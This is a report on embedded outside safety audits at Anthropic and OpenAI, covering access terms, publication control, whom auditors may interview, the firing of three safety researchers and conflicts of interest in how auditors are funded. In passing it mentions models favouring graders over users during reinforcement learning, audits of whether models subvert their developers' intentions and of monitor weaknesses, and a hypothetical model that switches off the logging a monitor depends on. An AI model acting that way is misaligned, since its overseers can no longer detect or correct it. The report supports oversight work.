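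METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three access tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions, but Reuters doesn't name any. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty that would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended, and it was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Reuters reports that all the partnerships except METR's are at an early stage, with more limited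 access.

The employee-like access that Anthropic describes applies to six people from one organisation. Most of what is public about their terms comes from Anthropic, and METR did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for agreeing a scope, the secure environment on site, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the general offer of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with staff. But each auditor receives only what its evaluation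 is supposed to need, and the four evaluations are quite different.

Apollo Research has the broadest research question. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert alignment or controls, either their own or their successors'. Six people are a large share of Apollo's small staff. If all six work full time, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, compared with six person-weeks in the summer pilot.

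OpenAI expressed Apollo's task as four claims to check in two stages, in a passage quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out such subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it

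For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results and records of interventions in training. It also promised access to monitoring systems, the behaviour they had flagged, and researchers who could provide context. The emphasis on training follows from earlier joint work, in which Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader wanted over what users asked for. (In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for its answers.)

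OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible or for reasons of security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may discuss confidential matters with. If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that formal conversations must go on record and that the team works on OpenAI's equipment.

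METR's first assessment covers a single training run, the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had done. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's own proposal. In that proposal, published in October and quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR said that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The two sides have also preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, following on from the summer pilot, without settling its scope.

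Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay at OpenAI from early December, during which Transluce staff will examine how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. OpenAI uses these evaluations in post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves. The team will get a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw chains of thought. It may also read selected evaluations, safety documentation and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and use some of its own tools on the models. A follow-up of about eight weeks, with broader access, is planned for early 2027.

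Transluce's account is also the clearest about who can refuse what. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee. Transluce calls the committee independent but does not say whether it can order the company to grant a request.

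Goodfire's role is closer to technical support than to an audit, because it is not checking claims on the public's behalf. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own tools to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour, which may make the models safer. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for this work, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

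| Arrangement | Question | Team and time | Main access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (summer pilot) | Weaknesses in the monitoring of AI agents | Two researchers, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | The monitoring system, on company devices | Escorts |
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, announced October 2026 | Internal systems, roughly as for risk assessment teams; open contact with employees | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
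| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Under way in October 2026 | What the narrow review requires | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Approved employees only; OpenAI can withhold information on three grounds |
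| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Announced November 2026 | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run; second assessment not settled |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, raw chain of thought, selected evaluations, transcripts | OpenAI approves the team and decides on further requests |
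| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Announced November 2026 | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to everything a risk assessor there can see, except for three categories. OpenAI's agreements give auditors access only to listed items. This difference probably matters more than the length of either list. An auditor with broad access may come across a problem that nobody mentioned, whereas one limited to listed items has to know what to request. The Hugging Face investigators knew to ask for more transcripts only because they happened to have a second set of records to compare with the first.

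### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It had just negotiated that access and had no obvious reason to understate it.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors appeared to be allowed to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no Slack would hardly be an employee. The Slack point is strong because internal messages show what people thought before they knew an auditor would ask.

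Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Anthropic's terms also differ between auditors. These differences make it hard to know what "embedded" means in a given case, though they are not a fault in themselves.

thezvi, who welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen good evaluators, noted that none of the four is checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo had given exactly this kind of question as a reason for embedding in September. METR's second assessment would address part of it, if the two sides agree on a scope.

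Three safety researchers who had recently left OpenAI sharply criticized the November announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. According to thezvi, OpenAI had dismissed all three, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration, and they had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why these conversations were happening at all, given Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. The three may have a grievance over losing their jobs, but Balesni's account is firsthand and fits the published terms.

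Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming things they learn informally.

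Ahmad's point has some merit. An outsider who can study checkpoints and transcripts from a developer's largest training run has far more to work with than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI also engaged four organisations at once, while Anthropic had given its deepest access to only one, after a year of regular joint work. For a well-defined question, such as whether a set of tests measures deception properly, access to the right material may be more useful than general access to the building.

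The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse. Nobody had codified embedded evaluations, but METR had published its proposals in October, and Anthropic's agreement with METR was a month old. The AI Evaluator Forum also had a standard on minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators, which Transluce will use to document its terms at OpenAI. In any case, Altman himself chose the term "employee-like" when there was no standard.

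thezvi also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The agreements plausibly do meet the accord. They don't amount to employee-like access on any ordinary reading of the phrase, so as of November OpenAI had not kept the pledge. It could still do so, and the planned follow-up with Transluce is some evidence that it means to go further.

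### Apollo's complaint about its scope

The disagreement became public again in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). TechCrunch reported the complaint, and outside experts told it that such a limit would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their makers intend.

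Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. According to Infobae, Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far by computing power, along with its transcripts, the monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

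Chen's description of the access is compatible with Meinke's, because a reinforcement learning run, however large, is one part of one model's training. They disagree about whether this run is the whole assessment or only its beginning. Chen spoke of initial access, and OpenAI had always planned Apollo's work in two stages. Meinke said that OpenAI was treating the one run as the full scope. Neither publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI did not specify which part of Meinke's statement it considered wrong.

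If the scope stayed at one run, Apollo could not properly answer the questions it was given. It could look for rewards in that run that encouraged subversion, but other stages of training might have created the same incentive. It could check whether the monitors caught suspicious reasoning in the run's transcripts. But to check the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, it would need records of how OpenAI's staff and systems use the models, which a training run doesn't contain. In November OpenAI had also promised Apollo selected models, not just one, for the first stage alone.

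Nightingale similarly called the access insufficient in a memo and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also reported this concern. The prediction assumes that OpenAI grants no more access, but further access was still under negotiation. METR, Transluce and Goodfire declined to comment to TechCrunch or did not respond, so it is unclear whether they had the same problem. As Chen suggested, Meinke's complaint may itself have been a bargaining tactic, but an auditor that cannot compel access has few other ways to apply pressure.

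### Google, Meta and xAI

According to UA.News, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House agreement on independent evaluations alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. A signatory could hire outsiders to test its models in the usual way, without placing anyone inside the company. Google and Meta took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in the year, but xAI did not.

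## Who controls what auditors publish and what employees may tell them?

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets it publicly explain the conditions it works under and what it could not do. Apollo calls this an essential part of the pilot. Without that right, Meinke might have had to keep his complaint about the scope to himself, as METR would have had to after its 2023 pilots. Other terms in these agreements determine whether an auditor can publish a finding, how much evidence it can show, and whether it can use what employees say.

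### Confidentiality, review and approval

The basic restriction is a confidentiality agreement, in which the auditor promises not to disclose what the developer shows it. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts defined confidential information to include the outputs of any non-public model and any work the tester produced by using one. A tester's own findings about an unreleased model were therefore OpenAI's confidential information. The tester could publish non-commercial research only after submitting it to OpenAI and getting written approval.

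Under these contracts, a version of a model counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the time the tester wants to publish. Suppose a tester finds in May that an early checkpoint lies about its own actions, and OpenAI releases a later version in June. The tester can repeat the test on the public version, but if the lying has become rarer or harder to detect, the stronger evidence from May stays confidential. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will probably be obsolete. Another makes the contract's terms confidential too, so a tester who signed it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what restrictions it had accepted.

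In advance review, the developer reads the draft before publication. It can correct mistakes and point out secrets, which is useful to both sides, but its comments can also lead auditors to weaken a finding they were free to publish. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The two organizations said that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers who see only the final version can't judge how much the changes in emphasis mattered.

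If the developer also has a right of approval, it can stop publication. OpenAI had this right over METR's reports on GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. After the GPT-5 report came out, Lucas Sato of METR said it left out details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said the omissions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

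METR said in a footnote that, for GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text for confidential information and not for its conclusions about safety. METR did not change any conclusions or the tone because of the review. It could publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, although it considered the review reasonable and the evaluation an excellent step forward.

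There is no sign that OpenAI abused its right in either case. But nobody has tested the informal understanding on a very damaging finding, when a company would be most tempted to enforce the contract. It's also odd that the text needed approval from communications staff, who mostly protect the company's reputation, when lawyers and engineers can identify trade secrets.

Redaction by category is a narrower power. The agreement lists the kinds of information the developer can remove, such as intellectual property, and the auditor can publish the rest. These redactions can still remove the evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI allowed the Hugging Face report to include fewer than a third of the excerpts from the agents' reasoning, which were the best evidence of why the agents acted as they did.

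A short public summary is sometimes justified. The summer pilot that tested OpenAI's monitoring produced a long private report and a short public summary. Publishing the full details of the weaknesses it found might have helped someone exploit them. But readers of the summary have to trust that OpenAI understood how serious the weaknesses were and dealt with them.

### The negotiations of October 2026

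In September Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

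The companies worried that auditors working on the inside would take proprietary information to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the two sides had discussed having the developer's employees watch the auditors at work, and barring auditors inside one company from working inside another at the same time. These measures address the worry better than control over publication does, because an auditor who wanted to pass a secret to a competitor would be unlikely to put it in a public report. Requiring approval of the text mainly prevents accidental disclosure, which redaction can also prevent. OpenAI later included cool-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors.

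Anthropic gave a further reason that applies to auditors it hasn't worked with before. It reserves the right to comment on and approve their reports while they learn how its models operate and the two sides establish a working relationship. These auditors are more likely to misread an internal document, but Anthropic could correct a misreading by commenting on the draft, without the power to stop publication.

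Both companies disputed parts of Reuters' account, but neither denied it outright. Anthropic said it was not accurate to say that it sought significant control in all of its discussions. It also said it had told evaluators already known to it that they control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

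The companies may have had other motives. Reuters notes that both are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, in the same week that the company announced its embedded assessors. An auditor's published findings could affect a share price or be used in court. Nobody has shown that such worries shaped the terms, but they would give a company reason to want control even over findings that contain no trade secrets.

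In a public letter in September, evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without agreed standards, developers' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication, private interviews with staff, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

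### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. As Reuters reported, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier will have similar publication rights. SecureBio and others in the lowest tier need approval to publish, much as OpenAI's testers did in 2025, though Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's publication rights.

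OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo allows confidential information to be redacted, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but does not allow a finding to be redacted simply because it is unfavourable. This protection may be hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will nearly always contain something confidential. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess.

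Under another rule in the agreement, which thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if it can establish the finding independently or if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. This is sensible because employees can be wrong and an auditor shouldn't publish gossip as fact. But OpenAI controls both conditions, since it decides whether to attest and whether Apollo gets the records needed to establish the finding independently. Requesting an attestation may also reveal that somebody talked, and if only a few employees knew the fact, OpenAI could probably guess who.

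If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. People in the field call an auditor's right to state publicly what it could not see, test or publish "meta-transparency". Readers learn more from such a statement than they did from METR's silence in 2023, because they at least know that something is missing. But a refused attestation might conceal a scandal or a harmless detail about hardware, and readers who are told only that OpenAI refused have little basis for deciding which.

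Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI's alignment evaluations, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Transluce can say publicly whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete, unredacted findings.

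| Arrangement | Developer's control over publication | What the auditor could or can tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI reviewed and approved the report | METR disclosed the review and the kinds of material removed |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Communications and legal staff had to approve the text; OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on non-public information | METR disclosed these terms and could freely publish what relied only on public information |
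| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2025–26 | Anthropic's answers to the assurance checklist stayed private | METR published its criticisms, and in 2026 its verdicts on unrevised texts |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | Long private report | Short public summary |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Conclusions, with 30 of more than 100 excerpts |
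| Anthropic, lowest tier | Approval required | What Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, middle tier | Redactions only | Findings, and public challenges to redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, highest tier | Narrowly defined redactions; no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Findings, limits on access, and public challenges to redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; attestation or independent proof for what employees say | Conclusions, effects of redactions, and refused attestations |
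| Transluce at OpenAI | Redactions; no results about internal-only models | Results on released models, refused requests for access, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

### One finding under three agreements

Suppose an engineer tells an auditor over lunch that an unreleased model, while doing internal coding work, twice switched off the logging that a monitor relies on. The team turned the logging back on but never recorded an incident.

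At Anthropic, the engineer could talk to METR's team much as they would to a colleague. METR could then search the company's internal systems for traces of the two episodes. If it found any, it could publish the finding, because Anthropic can't veto findings about incidents and practices. Anthropic might require METR to remove a technical detail, but METR could object to that publicly. The finding would be less likely to be published if the only written record were in messages with Anthropic's lawyers, which METR can't see, because METR would then have only the engineer's word. The terms Reuters describes include no attestation rule, so METR could perhaps report the claim as unconfirmed, but it might reasonably hesitate to.

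At OpenAI, the same engineer might never get to tell Apollo that a model had switched off its logging. If OpenAI hasn't approved the engineer as a contact, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, and many people would drop the subject then. If OpenAI has approved the engineer, Apollo can hear the account but can't publish it yet. If the model and dates fall within its agreed scope, Apollo can look for proof in the monitoring records, though this could be difficult because the logging was off at the time. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo's report could state that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant to whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and that Apollo's conclusion on that claim is weaker as a result, but the public would not learn what the model had done.

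Transluce could not publish the finding while the model remained internal-only, even with perfect proof. It could include the episode in the unredacted version for the Safety and Security Committee, so that at least someone above the company's managers would know. In public, it could say that a restriction had meaningfully affected its conclusions, if that were true. But Transluce is assessing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and an episode during coding work might not change its conclusions about those at all, so the public report might contain no hint of it. If OpenAI released the model before Transluce's report came out, the ban on publishing about internal-only models might no longer apply, though the request for redactions still could.

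A developer can defend a ban on publishing results about internal-only models, since competitors could learn from those results what it is about to release. But the ban has a serious drawback, because the main argument for placing auditors inside companies was that dangerous behaviour can begin before release.

### What employees may tell auditors

The hypothetical engineer's position depends mostly on the developer's rules for contact with auditors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can suggest names for OpenAI's list of approved contacts, but OpenAI decides. Approval helps employees on the list in some ways, because they know they are allowed to talk and don't have to work out the limits themselves. It also lets the company leave out its internal critics. Even if OpenAI chose in good faith, it would naturally pick the people who built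 a system, and they may be the last to hear that other teams ignore its alarms. Von Arx told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

Apollo's formal conversations with OpenAI's staff are on the record. An engineer can comfortably explain in that setting how a monitor works, but would find it much harder to say that a manager told the team to ignore it. Private interviews, which METR asked for in October, would make this easier to say. They would also make it harder for the company to correct a false claim, since it may not know who made the claim or exactly what they said.

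Ordinary whistleblower protections may not help employees much when they talk to outside auditors. OpenAI's policy prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns and recognises their right to report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California attorney general's office. OpenAI has also run an anonymous hotline since April 2024, but its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. METR, Apollo and Transluce are private organisations, so an employee who takes a concern to one of them can't assume that the right to report to the government covers the conversation.

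### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni said he had also been involved. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

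OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. It said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". OpenAI did not say what information the three researchers had mishandled.

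The researchers gave their accounts on 8 October. Korbak wrote that the company had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but had not specified what he had said or when, and had put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied ever having shared any.

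Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, that contact with outside safety organisations was part of Korbak's work, or that OpenAI's stated reason was the handling of sensitive information. The two sides disagree about whether this was the real reason. Balesni's denial doesn't fully answer OpenAI's charge, because an employee can break rules on accessing or handling information without giving away intellectual property. The researchers' letter does say he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not discussing former employees in public, as thezvi acknowledges, but they don't explain why, if Korbak's account is accurate, it would not tell him what he had done.

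Without the details, an outsider can't say who is right, but the dismissals could discourage other employees either way. An OpenAI employee who reads that the main contact with METR lost his job over how he talked to METR, and can't find out what he did wrong, has good reason to say less to the next auditor. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to clearly set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to keep its promise to bring in auditors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

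Korbak and Balesni had both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and METR joined the November programme. OpenAI's protocols for that programme cover discussions between employees and assessors, which partly answers the request for clear rules. According to thezvi, however, the three former employees said the new structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. thezvi left open whether the dismissals had been justified, but thought they could add to the chilling effect of limits on whom assessors may speak to.

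## Who chooses and pays the auditors, and does that change what they report?

If a developer chooses an auditor, pays it and decides whether to invite it back, the auditor has a reason to soften its findings, even if its contract lets it publish them. Several of the best-known auditors take no fees from developers for this reason, but they still depend on developers for access and computing power.

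### Where the money comes from

METR is funded mainly by donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The figures aren't quite comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years, but METR can now afford to turn down work.

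Developers do give METR free tokens, including about $400,000 worth for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Hugging Face investigation. That is roughly 0.6% of the new commitments, so METR could probably pay for such tokens if it had to. It could not buy access to an unreleased model, which has no market price. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was also unpaid, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. However, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

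Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for their pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and lends them devices and a workspace. OpenAI has promised Apollo Research the tools and computing power for its tests, but it is unclear whether Apollo also receives a fee.

Goodfire is a business, and thezvi thought its role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its autonomy, but the prospect of such a large sale would give any auditor a much stronger reason to please a client than an ordinary fee would. This incentive matters less while Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it would matter a great deal if the public relied on Goodfire's verdict.

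Faculty has the most direct financial tie, because Anthropic pays for its work. Other money comes from investors. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, told CNBC that it had grown from 8 employees to about 30 in 2026, and it announced a $40 million funding round in August.

In all of the embedded arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer chooses the auditor, regardless of who pays. The auditor can decline an invitation or negotiate the terms.

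### The auditors' letter and Anthropic's deal with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, Faculty's parent. The same day, evaluators published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the public letter that Geoffrey Hinton and others signed. It sets three conditions for financial independence. Frontier developers should not own or govern an embedded auditor, the auditor should not have "other significant commercial business" with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings.

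The signatories did not ask developers to stop paying auditors. A fixed fee would meet the letter's conditions, so Anthropic's payments to Faculty don't break them by themselves. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is harder to reconcile with those conditions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches broad AI collaboration with Accenture* (2025) reports that the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. In Anthropic's announcement, Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said the partnership would help organisations "embed AI everywhere responsibly and at speed".

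Accenture therefore earns money by helping other companies use Claude, which its subsidiary Faculty is evaluating. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for certain work, Accenture might lose sales. Accenture also has a reason to want the truth, since its customers would blame it for a dangerous product. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents Accenture's experience with business users as an advantage. But a joint business group of this size is significant commercial business on any ordinary reading of the letter.

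Anthropic wrote that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, it said it would fund Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this position to a policy framework Anthropic published in June. The partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other non-profits about pilots that those groups would fund themselves.

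In October Anthropic set out its own test of independence: evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could pass the financial part of this test while failing the letter's test. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Even if Anthropic paid the full $1 billion to Accenture in equal annual instalments, it would add only about 0.3% to Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion a year.

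### How the conflict works

Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem. Reporting it raises the chance of losing the developer's future work, worth V, by r. If the auditor leaves it out, there is a probability q that someone finds out, which would cost the auditor P. An auditor who cared only about money would report the problem if qP were greater than rV. If the future work is worth $2 million and reporting raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points, reporting costs the auditor $1 million on average. If the chance of exposure is only 5%, exposure would have to cost more than $20 million for the auditor to be better off reporting.

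Auditors have consciences, and a good reputation matters more to them than to most businesses. But a developer's right to choose its auditor can distort the results even if nobody lies, because some honest auditors are stricter than others. If developers keep rehiring the lenient ones, the strict ones get less work and less experience, and the published verdicts become more favourable over time.

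An auditor that refuses fees no longer has money at stake in its relationship with the developer, but it still needs access for its research and its standing. Rumman Chowdhury, the former US science envoy, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return. The unpaid Hugging Face investigators admitted that worry about deterring other developers had influenced their report. This is the clearest evidence from the AI industry that an unpaid auditor can feel this pressure. There is also evidence that an auditor can resist it, since METR called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate while hoping for more access.

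The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluators, AEF-1, includes rules on conflicts of interest, but the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that they have large gaps. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) says the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the developer and offers him a job there at four times his salary, with equity, while he is still assessing the company. He also objects that the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators. Requiring auditors to report any job offer and step aside would easily close the first gap. The objection about future access is more fundamental, because no disclosure rule can remove that pressure while developers decide which auditors to invite back.

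### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, in which a private firm measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it, often less than proper measurements would have cost.

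Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years and left the rest under the existing rules. Plants in the first group could no longer choose their auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central pool paid each one a fixed fee high enough to cover honest work. Independent engineers visited a random selection of plants soon after the audits and repeated the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

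Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly only under the new ones, so the improvement can't have come simply from replacing bad firms with good ones.

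The plants under the new rules also cut their emissions, by a modest average of about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The largest cuts came from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for its audits.

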